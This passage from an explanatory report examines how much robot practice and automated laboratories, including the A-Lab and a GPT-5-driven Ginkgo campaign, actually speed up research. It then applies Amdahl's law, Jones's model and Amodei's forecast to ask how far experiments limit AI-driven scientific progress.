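3. A critic, a network that predicts future reward, scores all 16, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one.
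4. The system stores what happened and uses it to retrain all three parts. The critic learns from the reward, the editing policy learns to raise the critic's score, and the pretrained model learns to imitate the stored movements.

The reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. To judge earlier movements, the critic learns to match

target score = reward now + 0.99 × best score at the next step

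If the last sequence before success scores 1, the one before it scores 0.99 and the one before that about 0.98. The reward spreads backwards through the attempt, but only after the robot has succeeded. Unlike a random learner at the combination lock, the policy would typically earn a reward within about two attempts, because it already succeeded in 14 to 23 trials out of 30 before practice began.

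Dong and colleagues compared several methods on four of the tasks, which helps to show what each ingredient contributes.

| Method | Pretrained model | Learns from reward | Human corrections | Average successes in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | Yes | No | No | 18.8 |
| HG-DAgger | Yes | No | Yes | 20.5 |
| DSRL | Yes | Yes | No | 19.0 |
| HIL-SERL | No | Yes | Yes | 5.5 |
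| EXPO-FT | Yes | Yes | Yes | 30.0 |

The pretrained model and the corrections were not enough alone. On the pool shot, HG-DAgger succeeded 14 times, compared with 23 for plain imitation. DSRL learned from reward but could choose only among movements the pretrained model already tended to produce. HIL-SERL, which started without a pretrained model, did badly with the same amount of practice. With more practice it reached 27 out of 30 at picking up a cube, but only 13 at pool.

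### What the 19 minutes leave out

The figure counts only the robot's practice on each task. Before and during that practice, people also supplied:

- **Pretraining data.** Large models of this kind learn from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, according to Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*.
- **Demonstrations of the task.** An operator steered the robot through each task 10 to 40 times.
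- **Corrections.** The operator took over when the robot went wrong, often at first and eventually not at all.
- **Resets.** On some tasks, a person put the objects back after every attempt.
- **A success detector.** The team wrote a separate program for each task to recognise success, for example by counting candy-coloured pixels.

The practice also took longer than the length of the data it produced. In one experiment by Xu and colleagues, collecting five minutes of practice data took about 40 minutes. If the same ratio applied to EXPO-FT, collecting its 19.1 minutes of data would take about two and a half hours.

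QT-Opt's 800 hours are about 2,500 times as long as 19.1 minutes, but that ratio overstates how much robot learning improved, because the two systems learned different things. QT-Opt learned to pick up objects it had never seen, while EXPO-FT learned one task at a time with the same objects in different positions. EXPO-FT's most similar task, picking up a cube, took 14 minutes to learn. Repeating that for 1,000 objects would take 233 hours, although the later objects would probably go faster. QT-Opt also used no human demonstrations and needed little supervision, so a company with many robots but few staff might still prefer its approach.

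### Longer tasks and finer movements

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, had robots practise longer tasks, such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. The robots practised in rounds, and between rounds the team at the company Physical Intelligence retrained the policy on everything collected so far. A separate network estimated how many steps remained until success. The team then compared each action with that estimate:

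advantage = steps expected before − steps taken − steps expected after

Suppose the network predicts that the task will take 100 more steps. If it predicts only 70 more after the next 20, the advantage is 100 − 20 − 70 = 10, meaning the robot is ten steps ahead of the original estimate. Training labels each action positive if its advantage passes a threshold and negative otherwise, so the policy learns from failures as well as successes. In use, the policy is prompted for positive actions.

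Two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised the number of T-shirts and shorts folded per hour by 50 per cent. Boxes were harder, with 960 attempts in each round, 360 of them with human corrections. Output fell after the first round and reached twice its starting level only after the second. Assuming five minutes per attempt, the two rounds with boxes would take 160 hours, so practice on long tasks can still require a lot of robot time.

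Amin and colleagues describe their exploration as "largely greedy", meaning that the robot mostly takes the actions it already estimates to be best and finds new solutions through random variation or human help. This is reasonable for a policy that already works fairly well, but it would be a poor way to look for a solution very different from anything in the demonstrations.

Xu and colleagues' RL Token method concentrates practice on the few seconds where precision matters most, such as pushing a network cable into its socket. The large model stays fixed and supplies a compact summary of its input, along with a suggested movement. Two much smaller networks learn to improve that movement. After one to ten hours of demonstrations per task, the robot practised for 400 to 1,000 attempts, which produced 15 minutes to five hours of data. On a difficult screw-driving task, the success rate rose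 from 20 to 65 per cent.

The cable task is some of the best evidence that robots can learn things from practice that demonstrations don't teach them. Before practice, the robot often approached the socket, backed off and tried again. Afterwards, it pushed the plug in smoothly, and if the plug caught, it kept up the pressure and wiggled it. None of the demonstrations contained this technique. Half of the robot's insertions after practice were faster than any of the expert operators' demonstrations.

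Yet the robot found the technique by searching close to what it could already do. The training penalised movements that strayed far from the large model's suggestions, and removing that penalty hurt performance more than any other change the team tested. Replacing the model's summary with the output of an ordinary image-recognition network halved the number of successful insertions in a given time.

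Similar methods work for handling chemistry equipment, which matters for automated laboratories. *VLA-Precision* (Su, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 98.3 per cent on nine high-precision tasks after 45.8 minutes of training per task. The system also began with a pretrained model and demonstrations, and used human corrections.

### The data behind the head start

Companies are now collecting far more demonstration data than any robot has gathered by practice. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model from the electronics company Xiaomi trained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings, about 125 times QT-Opt's robot time. People made the recordings in homes, shops, factories and offices using handheld grippers fitted with cameras, so no robot was needed. The model learned to control robot arms and follow ordinary instructions from a further 10,000 hours or so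 of data, mostly from real robots.

Xiaomi tested the value of such recordings with a smaller set of 20,000 hours. Robots then attempted four household jobs, such as storing shoes, in places they had not seen before. Without the recordings, the success rate was 26 per cent. Using an eighth of them raised it to 53 per cent, and using the full set raised it to 75 per cent. Going from half the set to all of it added only six points, so more data still helped, but by less than before.

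These recordings show people who already knew how to handle objects, so the model copied the results of human practice rather than learning through a robot's own trial and error. The time spent collecting them is also spread across every task the model later helps with. If a prior takes 20,000 hours to collect and saves ten hours of practice per task, that time is recovered after 2,000 tasks. Collecting it for a single task would take far more time than it saved.

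### Whether practice carries over

Robots would also need less practice if what they learned on some tasks improved their performance on others. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, tested this only in simulation, letting π0.5 practise on between one and 144 tasks. Each task involved picking up a particular object in a particular room, and the robot made 200 attempts at each.

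Practising a single task made the robot worse at picking up other objects, but practising more tasks made it better. The best results, gains of 58 percentage points in unfamiliar rooms and 39 points on unfamiliar objects, came from methods with a critic. Methods that only imitated the successful attempts generalised much less.

The variety of the tasks mattered as well as their number. Practising with one object in up to 16 rooms hardly helped with new objects, while practising with many objects helped with both new objects and new rooms. Practising with a similar object also helped, as when a robot that had practised with spatulas did better with knives. But the method with the best overall results scored only 12 per cent on wine bottles, well below the original model. Practice did not carry over to new tasks at all in LIBERO, a second set of simulated tasks that differ more from one another.

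Practice can therefore build a prior for related tasks, at least in simulation. It is unknown whether the same gains appear on physical robots. The 144-task version took 28,800 attempts. At an assumed 30 seconds each, these would take one real robot 240 hours, not counting the time needed to furnish the rooms.

### Practising in simulation

A simulator replaces the physical robot with a program that calculates how objects move. Many copies can run at once, and resets are instant. Su and colleagues cite SimpleVLA-RL, a system whose success rate on a set of long simulated tasks rose from 17.1 to 91.7 per cent through practice in simulation.

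Simulation can also help a team decide how a real robot should learn. Kalashnikov and colleagues tested different inputs and rewards in simulation, then repeated the most promising comparisons on data they had already collected from real robots. The main findings held up, so they did not have to collect new robot data for every idea.

Friction and contact are hard to simulate accurately. Suppose a simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.5 for the half-kilogram object. A policy that presses with 6 newtons will succeed every time in simulation, but if the real coefficient is 0.3, the robot will drop the object. More practice in the same simulator won't reveal the mistake. Su and colleagues trained on real robots because differences between simulation and reality in vision and contact cause misalignment and unstable contact in precise work.

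Engineers can reduce the gap in several ways, but each has drawbacks. They can measure the real friction and adjust the simulator to match, but this takes physical experiments. They can vary the friction at random during training so that the policy works for a range of values, but a grip firm enough for the most slippery object may crush a fragile one. Or they can combine simulated practice with real data, which must first be collected. Su and colleagues cite RL-Co, which used real demonstrations to guide simulated training and raised real-world success by 24 and 20 per cent.

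Simulation saves the most physical practice on tasks where small errors in the simulated physics don't matter, such as moving an arm through open space. It saves less on tasks such as fitting a part into a tight hole or gripping a slippery object, where practice is most useful.

### Better learning or a better start

Practice time may have fallen because trial and error has become more efficient, or because prior knowledge has replaced most of it. The table shows how much each system practiced and what prior knowledge it started with. The HIL-SERL figure comes from Su and colleagues, who report it for that system's original tests.

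| System | Practice on physical robots | Head start |
|---|---|---|
| QT-Opt | About 800 robot-hours, for grasping in general | A script with 15–30% success |
| HIL-SERL | 1 to 2.5 hours per task | Pretrained image recognition, human corrections |
| RL Token | 15 minutes to 5 hours per task | Pretrained robot model, 1–10 hours of demonstrations |
| VLA-Precision | 45.8 minutes per task | Pretrained robot model, demonstrations |
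| EXPO-FT | 14 to 35 minutes per task | Pretrained robot model, 10–40 demonstrations |

HIL-SERL is the most informative comparison because it came close to perfect success within hours without a large pretrained robot model. Much of the drop from hundreds of hours to a few therefore came from changes other than pretraining, including narrower tasks, human help and algorithms that reuse data many times. EXPO-FT, for instance, makes 20 training updates for each new step of experience, which partly replaces robot time with computing. But HIL-SERL did badly in Dong and colleagues' tests, where objects started in a wider range of positions, so the pretrained model seems to matter most when the robot has to handle this variety.

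Dong and colleagues also tested their system on cube picking and egg flipping with parts of it removed. It still reached 30 out of 30 without the pretrained weights or without human corrections, but took longer in either case. This is good evidence that the learning method is efficient by itself, although it covers at most two of the eight tasks.

Even so, prior knowledge probably replaced most of the trial and error in the 19-minute result. Imitation alone had already brought the success rate across the eight tasks to 68 per cent, so the robot never had to discover from scratch how to flip an egg. Practice added the remaining 32 points, while further imitation with corrections mostly failed to achieve this gain. Those points matter a great deal to anyone who wants to use the robot, but gaining them required a much smaller search than learning the whole skill would have.

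The 19-minute figure is thus a reasonable guide for tasks that a person can demonstrate and that resemble those in the training data. It is of little use for tasks that no one knows how to do, such as handling a new material that behaves unlike any other. A robot would then have no demonstrations to copy, and small changes to familiar movements might never earn it a first reward. QT-Opt is a closer precedent for such tasks, but even its 580,000 attempts began with a script written by people who knew roughly how to pick things up.

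## Automated laboratories in working use

A robot practising a pool shot can see at once whether the ball went in. In a laboratory, getting a result may take a day of incubation and a second machine to read the sample, and the reading may be wrong. Researchers rarely count this work when they compare search methods, but it matters much more in campaigns to discover or improve something.

### BASF's search for an ammonia catalyst

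The German chemical company BASF ran one of the largest catalyst searches in history, without computers or robots. In 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber showed that nitrogen and hydrogen would combine at high pressure over the metal osmium to make ammonia, the basis of artificial fertiliser:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

Haber knew from theory which conditions to aim for. Four molecules of gas become two, so high pressure favours ammonia. The reaction gives off heat, so low temperatures also favour ammonia, but they make the reaction too slow to be useful. Haber could not predict from theory which solid would speed up the reaction, and osmium, which did, was far too scarce for a factory.

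Alwin Mittasch, who led the search at BASF, suspected that good catalysts would be found among metals that combine with nitrogen, and that mixtures would work better than pure elements. His colleagues built small high-pressure reactors that needed only about two grams of catalyst, and ran many of them side by side. By early 1912 they had carried out about 6,500 tests on some 2,500 substances.

Early in the work, in November 1909, the team found that a sample of Swedish magnetite, an iron ore, worked far better than the iron they had tried before, but magnetite from other places did not. They suspected that impurities made the difference, so they added other substances to pure iron in controlled amounts. Small quantities of aluminium oxide and potassium made iron an excellent catalyst. BASF opened its first ammonia plant in 1913, and manufacturers still use iron catalysts of this kind.

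Most of the search was screening, which is close to trial and error, but theory had fixed the conditions and hunches had narrowed the candidates. The experiments on impurities were designed ones, because they tested an explanation for a surprising result. The team could test candidates accurately because its small reactors reproduced the heat and pressure of a factory. The team did not need to know how the catalyst worked, which chemists established only decades later.

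### The mobile robotic chemist

In 2020, Andrew Cooper and colleagues at the University of Liverpool described a robot arm on a wheeled base that moved around an ordinary laboratory and used the same kinds of instruments a person would. They used it to search for a mixture that would produce more hydrogen from water when exposed to light. The robot ran 688 experiments in eight days, in batches of 16, using Bayesian optimisation to choose the amounts of ten ingredients. The best mixture produced hydrogen about six times as fast as the starting one.

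The program's choices were an adaptive design, but people had chosen the ten ingredients, each for a chemical reason. They included dyes, for example, because dyes might help the mixture absorb more light. The program had no information about chemistry and found only from the results that the dyes did not help.

The robot worked for 172 hours (90 per cent) of the 192-hour campaign. Building the system had taken about two years, roughly 90 times as long, and an acceleration factor does not include this time.

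### The A-Lab and its disputed materials

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic powders. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave it a list of compounds to make, which calculations had predicted to be stable. Robots weighed and mixed the starting powders, heated them in furnaces and measured the products by X-ray diffraction, which identifies a crystal by the pattern of X-rays it scatters. The laboratory tested 353 recipes in 17 days.

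According to the corrected paper, the automated laboratory run by Gerbrand Ceder made 36 of its 57 target compounds. In Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab*, Ceder said that a human chemist may make a compound in two weeks, or spend six months without success.

The A-Lab chose recipes in two ways. For each target, machine-learning models first proposed up to five recipes by analogy with published ones. These recipes amounted to a short fixed schedule based on prior knowledge, and they produced 30 of the 36 successes. If none of them gave a yield above 50 per cent, an adaptive program proposed more. It modelled solids as reacting two at a time, and it recorded which pairs had reacted and what they formed. The program could then skip any new recipe that would lead to the same intermediate products as one already tried, which cut the number of recipes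 to consider by as much as 80 per cent.

The program also avoided intermediates that released little energy when they turned into the target, because such reactions tend to be slow. For one compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen, it found a route whose last step released almost ten times as much energy, and the yield rose by about 70 per cent. The adaptive stage improved the yield of nine targets, six of which the first recipes had not produced at all.

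Slow reactions accounted for 11 of the 17 clear failures. A chemist would routinely regrind the failed samples and heat them to higher temperatures, but the program did not have that option. Researchers obtained two more targets when they did this with some of the samples, regrinding them by hand.

The original paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. An outside critique, described in Chemistry World, concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Part of the problem is that the database of predictions lists every compound as perfectly ordered, with each kind of atom in its own place, while in a real crystal two metals may share the same places at random. A predicted compound can therefore look new when chemists already know its disordered form, and the ordered and disordered forms can have very similar X-ray patterns.

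In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues responded to concerns about how they had identified the structures and about their claims of novelty. The corrected paper describes the targets as new to the laboratory, meaning absent from the data used to train its recipe models. The researchers also rechecked the X-ray patterns by hand and found four of the reported successes inconclusive.

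The dispute over what the laboratory made in its 17 days of synthesis went on for more than two years. It undermines the count of discoveries, which made the campaign look so remarkable, but not the evidence that robots can make and test many powders quickly. A wrong reading can also misdirect the next choice of experiment, because an adaptive program stops searching once it classifies a result as a success.

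### GPT-5 and the cost of making proteins

The largest of these campaigns paired GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025, with the robots of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes their effort to lower the cost of making a glowing test protein without living cells. The method mixes DNA that encodes the protein with lysate (the contents of broken-up bacteria) and a long list of salts, sugars and other ingredients.

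GPT-5 chose the mixtures, and robots filled plastic plates with them, incubated the plates and measured the glow. Each plate held 78 mixtures, with four copies of each to average out errors. The campaign had six rounds.

| Round | Plates | Different mixtures | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | No earlier results; GPT-5 relied on its training |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 |
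| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | New ingredients, many suggested by GPT-5 |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Better DNA and lysate; internet, computer and a rival team's paper |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Similar to round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | A new way of selecting GPT-5's designs |

The paper gives a total of 29,527 mixtures for these rounds, although the separate figures add up to 28,008. Including other tests, the team ran more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures in six months. The last three rounds took two months.

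The first round was a broad screen based on prior knowledge, and later rounds used adaptive designs with very large batches. GPT-5 also wrote notes explaining its hypotheses, so its choices were further from trial and error than BASF's screening. But each round tested thousands of mixtures, so the campaign didn't depend on choosing each one well.

The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the best published one, a saving of 40 per cent. It also produced 27 per cent more protein per litre. The $698 figure comes from another team's paper, so differences between the laboratories could explain part of the saving.

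Part of the saving also came from Ginkgo's standard protocol rather than from GPT-5. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90 per cent of the cost of the published mixture, and Ginkgo's protocol used less of both, with the same amounts in every reaction. By the published figures, the cost of a litre fell from $1,676 to about $1,283, and lysate and DNA accounted for more than four-fifths of that reduction. If the lysate and DNA in the new mixture had cost as much as in the old one, and its protein yield had stayed the same, the protein would have cost about $530 per gram, a saving of 24 per cent.

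Even the higher yield has several possible causes. Results improved sharply in the fourth round, but by then the staff had improved the DNA and lysate and had given GPT-5 better tools, more detailed data and the rival team's paper. Nobody can tell from one campaign how much each change contributed.

Yields in the robots' plates were also an imperfect guide to yields in the tubes that staff filled by hand for the headline comparison, because reactions get less oxygen in the plates' small wells. The cheapest mixture produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in tubes but 0.29 in the wells. Another produced 0.78 in the wells, the most of the six leading mixtures, but came second to last in tubes. A company that wanted to make protein in tubes might have learned more from fewer tests in tubes.

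The campaign also provides little evidence about why the best mixtures work. In the last round, mixtures with an ingredient called spermidine typically made almost twice as much protein as those without it. But GPT-5 chose which mixtures contained spermidine, and those mixtures may have differed in other ways too. Smith and colleagues call explanations of this kind plausible but say they need further experiments. They also tried one of the leading mixtures on 12 other proteins, and it made six of them in amounts visible with a standard laboratory stain.

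### Where the six months went

GPT-5 took about an hour per cycle to analyse results and propose new experiments, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. An incubation usually took 20 hours. If all the plates in each round had been incubated together, six rounds of both steps would have taken a little over five days. Everything else, including queues for the machines, took the other 25 weeks or so.

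Some of that time went on reducing measurement errors. In the first round, results from copies of the same mixture often varied by more than 40 per cent, because some ingredients were precipitating out of solution and one machine was dispensing others inaccurately. Staff tested the solutions by hand and changed several of them, which brought the typical variation down to 17 per cent. Without this work, GPT-5 would have been choosing its next mixtures based largely on noise.

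The paper's list of contributions credits two people with running GPT-5's design work and the related analysis. Eight prepared and loaded materials and did the manual experiments, eight made lysate, seven made the DNA and six monitored the laboratory remotely. Choosing experiments therefore seems to have been a small part of the labour, although the list shows only how many people did each task, not how many hours they spent.

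GPT-5 made few serious mistakes, partly because a program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. Because of these rejections, the team had GPT-5 generate twice as many designs as it needed. Two faulty plates out of 480 still got through. In one, an error in converting units left only two sugars in every well. In the other, GPT-5 tried to fit in extra ingredients, and Scientific American reports that it did so by setting the amount of water below zero. The staff ran that plate anyway, with slightly too much liquid in each well.

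The ingredients were cheap. Almost 150,000 measurements at 20 microlitres each come to about three litres, which would cost around $5,000 at the price of the published mixture, excluding plates, machines and staff. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that people had to improve the protocol and handle ingredients, and that the results cover only one protein and one production system.

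### Nights, jams and running costs

Automated laboratories can run at night, but they sometimes need human help. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that a jammed rack, a spilled sample or a missing ingredient can halt the A-Lab. Its robots cannot always restart themselves, so a graduate student gets an alert, logs in from bed, looks through the cameras and tries to fix the fault. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so the robots could start it.

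Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023) describes the A-Lab's robots as working around the clock, but this is their schedule, not a measure of how many hours they do useful work. If a fault at midnight isn't fixed until eight in the morning, the laboratory loses a third of the day. The Liverpool robot's 90 per cent is one of the few measured figures for working time, and it covers only eight days.

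Ginkgo's founders told Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) that people must still supply the right questions and constraints. Automation has moved the work of one founder, Reshma Shetty, towards designed experiments. She used to rush the design to leave enough time for the pipetting, but now she spends longer on it and leaves the robots to do the rest overnight.

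Writing instructions for the robots also takes time. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government centre, has built an AI agent that turns a researcher's goal into commands for a robot that studies battery materials. PNNL (2026) reports that the robot allows five to ten times as many experiments as is practical by hand. Sisson says the A-Lab works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, so the gain from automation varies greatly with the task.

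Robots still cannot do some laboratory tasks at all. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can’t Do Science* (2026) describes a graduate student at Harvard who has implanted tiny lenses in the brains of hundreds of mice and calls the surgery more of an art than a science. Even if an AI chose such experiments well, it would have to wait for her to do the surgery before it got any data.

Equipment costs vary just as widely. Sisson mentions a $47 million Ginkgo system at the Pacific Northwest laboratory and a $1 million set-up that one engineer and one microbiologist run to study the gut microbes of cattle. Over five years at 21 experiments a day, $1 million comes to about $26 per experiment, before wages and materials. Scientific American reports that Ginkgo now runs experiments for outside users, starting at $39 per run.

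### Campaigns that look for explanations

Most automated laboratories look for better recipes. For example, NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (2026) describes a system that can search hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions.

In a 2026 campaign at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, researchers added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, the early drug-discovery robot, and used it to study brewer's yeast (Wik, 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*). They gave the system the yeast's genome, what is known about its metabolism and the results of earlier studies. The system picked out promising questions, recommended experiments to test them and revised its hypotheses based on the results.

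This campaign is closer to designed experimentation than the others. Wik does not report the number of experiments, the duration or the cost, so readers cannot tell whether the approach was efficient. The researchers still see people as essential for setting priorities and judging what a finding means.

Andrew Beam, of the AI company Lila Sciences, told Sisson that most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize are limited by intelligence, not by the number of experiments. His company sells AI for scientific reasoning, so he has a commercial interest in this view. Ammonia synthesis is at least a partial counterexample, because it needed thousands of tests as well as good theory. Haber and his BASF colleague Carl Bosch both won Nobel Prizes for their work on it.

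### Many experiments or many rounds

The campaigns had very different ways of using their time.

| Campaign | Experiments | Duration | Experiments per day | Who or what chose them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASF, to early 1912 | About 6,500 | About 2.5 years | 7 | Chemists |
| Mobile robotic chemist | 688 | 8 days | 86 | Bayesian optimisation |
| A-Lab | 353 | 17 days | 21 | Recipe models, then an adaptive program |
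| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | About 36,000 | 6 months | 200 | GPT-5 |

Ginkgo's robots tested more than twice as many mixtures a day as the Liverpool robot. But the Liverpool robot completed 43 rounds in eight days, while GPT-5, using Ginkgo's robots, had one round a month. A learner that gains a lot from each result would benefit more from Liverpool's frequent rounds, while one that needs to average out noise or cover many ingredients might do better with Ginkgo's higher daily volume.

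Hur and Lee warn that measurement can also limit an automated laboratory. In their planned laboratory for 3D-printed metal, a quick hardness test would often replace a slower strength test. But the hardness test cannot detect hidden pores that make a part break, so the system would need to determine when to run the strength test.

None of these figures measures how much time or money design saved, because that would require running the same campaign another way. The A-Lab used two methods, but its adaptive program received only the targets that the first recipes had failed to make, so the two methods' success rates are not comparable. Ginkgo and OpenAI paid for the GPT-5 study and employed everyone who wrote it, so they had a stake in the result. Smith and colleagues believe that the speed and scale of their campaign would have been impossible without a laboratory driven by a language model,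 but an ordinary optimiser can also choose mixtures to fill plates. The team could have compared the two without extra plates by giving GPT-5 half of the 62 plates in the fifth round and an optimiser the other half, with the same ingredients and earlier results.

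## Models and forecasts of how experiments limit AI-driven progress

In the Ginkgo campaign, GPT-5 took about an hour to choose each month's experiments, so faster thinking would have saved almost no time. Faster thinking could save a lot of time in projects where people mostly read, calculate and plan. Forecasts of how quickly AI could advance technology therefore depend on how much of the work consists of experiments, and on whether AI can shorten those too.

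### Amdahl's law

The simplest model comes from computing. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as the other parts allow. The same reasoning applies to research. Suppose experiments take a share *x* of a project's time and thinking takes the rest. If an AI does the thinking *k* times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (*x* + (1 − *x*)/*k*)

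If experiments take up half of a project's time, thinking ten times as fast makes the project 1.8 times as fast, and thinking 100 times as fast makes it 1.98 times as fast. Even instant thinking would only double the project's speed. If experiments take up a tenth of the time, instant thinking would make the project ten times as fast.

An AI can raise this limit by spending less time on experiments. If it cuts that time by a factor of *a*, the *x* in the formula becomes *x*/*a*, and the limit with instant thinking becomes *a*/*x*.

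| Share of time spent on experiments | Limit with the same experiments | Limit if experiment time falls 1.3-fold | Limit if it falls sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.6 | 12 |
| 10% | 10 | 13 | 60 |

The median acceleration factor was 6 in the laboratory comparisons, and the factor was 1.3 in the small test against people. People are the better baseline because an AI would mostly replace scientists who already choose their experiments with some care. But the algorithms in those studies were far less capable than the AI in most forecasts, and the factors are based on the number of experiments rather than the time they take.

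An AI that thinks faster than people can also think more about each project. Suppose it thinks 100 times as fast and gives a project ten times as much thought, so thinking takes a tenth as long as before. If thinking used to take half the project's time and the extra thought halves the time spent on experiments, the project runs 3.3 times as fast, compared with 1.98 times without the extra thought.

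Amdahl's law assumes that thinking and experiments take turns. Scientists often plan the next experiment while the current one is running, so faster thinking saves less time. The share of time that experiments need is also easy to overstate. In the six-month GPT-5 campaign, incubation and analysis could have fitted into about five days. Queues, repairs and preparation took up most of the rest. Better organisation might shorten these delays, and removing them entirely would have made the campaign about 35 times as fast without changing the biology.

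### Jones's model of research

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, offers a more general model. Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, treats research as a large set of tasks, such as framing a question, collecting data and analysing it. The tasks combine as follows:

rate of progress = *ζZ*^φ × [∫₀¹ *r*(*j*)^θ d*j*]^(1/θ)

*Z* is whatever the researchers want to improve, such as the efficiency of a solar cell, and *r*(*j*) is the output of task *j*. The part in square brackets, with its exponent, is a kind of average over all the tasks. The exponent φ describes whether progress gets easier or harder as *Z* rises, and *ζ* is a constant.

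The negative number θ sets the strength of the bottlenecks. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and the output of one becomes unlimited. Their ordinary average would rise without limit, but with θ at −1, the formula gives their harmonic mean, which rises only to 2. Amdahl's law likewise gives a twofold speedup when half of a project becomes instant. More negative values of θ make the weakest tasks matter even more.

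Two other quantities determine what AI can contribute, namely the share of tasks that machines perform and how productive they are at those tasks. Researchers then divide a fixed budget among all the tasks to make the fastest progress.

In one of Jones's examples, θ is −1 and machines account for a third of research spending. If *s* is that share and the machines become infinitely productive, the rate of progress rises by a factor of

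(1 − *s*)^(−1/*b*), where *b* = θ/(θ − 1)

Here *b* is 1/2, so the factor is (2/3)⁻², or 2.25, which is the product of two equal gains. The machine tasks no longer slow progress, which makes it 1.5 times as fast. They also no longer cost anything, so the researchers can spend 1.5 times as much on the remaining tasks. Most of the benefit comes early, since machines ten times as productive make progress 1.7 times as fast, and machines 100 times as productive make it twice as fast.

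"Machines" in this example include microscopes, telescopes and buildings. If AI can take the place of only half of that spending, infinite productivity raises the rate of progress by 44 per cent. But if infinitely productive machines also did a quarter of the tasks that people now do, progress would be four times as fast, and if they did 90 per cent, it would be 225 times as fast. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. The figure of 225 assumes that laboratory equipment also becomes infinitely productive, and Jones acknowledges that such multiples are harder to reach if it does not.

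The estimate of −1 for θ comes from an earlier study by Ahmadpoor and Jones of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The study examined how the mix of people in a team affects its results, so it is indirect evidence about machines. Jones also observes that a computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

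Jones expects superintelligence to speed up pure mathematics and software enormously, but drug development and particle physics perhaps only modestly. Recent events fit the prediction for mathematics, which has seen a jump in output that no laboratory science has matched. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, mentions a single batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts.

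### Experiments as the task AI cannot speed up

In Jones's 2.25-fold example, the remaining bottleneck is human work. Jones does not single out experiments, but the model can be applied to them by assuming that AI does everything else at no cost. If experiments take a share *x* of spending, the limit is then *x*^(−1/*b*).

| Strength of bottlenecks | Limit if experiments take half of spending | Limit if they take a tenth |
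|---|---|---|
| θ = −1/2 | 8 | 1,000 |
| θ = −1 | 4 | 100 |
| θ = −2 | 2.8 | 32 |
| The weakest task sets the pace | 2 | 10 |

Most of these limits are higher than those from Amdahl's law because researchers are assumed to spend the money they save on more experiments. That assumption is realistic for a search through catalysts, where adding a second robot doubles the number of samples tested, but not for a study of ageing in mice, where extra money can't speed up the ageing. When waiting is the main constraint, the Amdahl's law limits of 2 and 10 are a better guide.

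The application also assumes that each experiment remains as useful as before. If better design made every experiment six times as informative, all the figures in the table would rise sixfold. A forecaster who uses the model therefore needs a separate estimate of how far reasoning can replace experiments.

Another weak point is Jones's assumption that one laboratory's spending does not affect the price of equipment and labour. If millions of AI systems needed laboratory time, its price would rise until someone built more laboratories. The gains might also shrink over time, since there is evidence that progress in some fields gets harder as they advance.

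### Amodei's forecast for biology

Amodei approached the same problem without equations. Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds to output, and he proposed asking the same about "marginal returns to intelligence". An air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory that is waiting for its cells to grow may gain little from more intelligence. He named five factors that can limit what intelligence achieves:

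- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and chemical reactions take time to produce results.
- **The need for data.** Biologists often lack measurements that isolate one effect from thousands of others.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow so quickly that even a huge increase in computing power extends predictions only slightly.
- **Constraints from people.** Clinical trials, for example, involve regulations and paperwork.
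- **Physical laws.** Amodei treats these as absolute.

He expects the other limits to loosen with time. An AI that has to wait for animal experiments at first might later find a way to learn the same things from cells in a dish.

He forecasts that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He estimates that major discoveries, made about once a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. These discoveries are often tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, for measuring or altering living things. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

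Amodei argues that intelligence is the main constraint on such discoveries because a small number of people make them, often the same people more than once, and because many could have come years earlier. He points out that scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes. Part of that delay, however, came from the need for experiments, which a cleverer biologist might have run sooner but could not have skipped. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but no experiment showed that they protect bacteria from viruses until 2007, and working out how the system cuts DNA took several more years.

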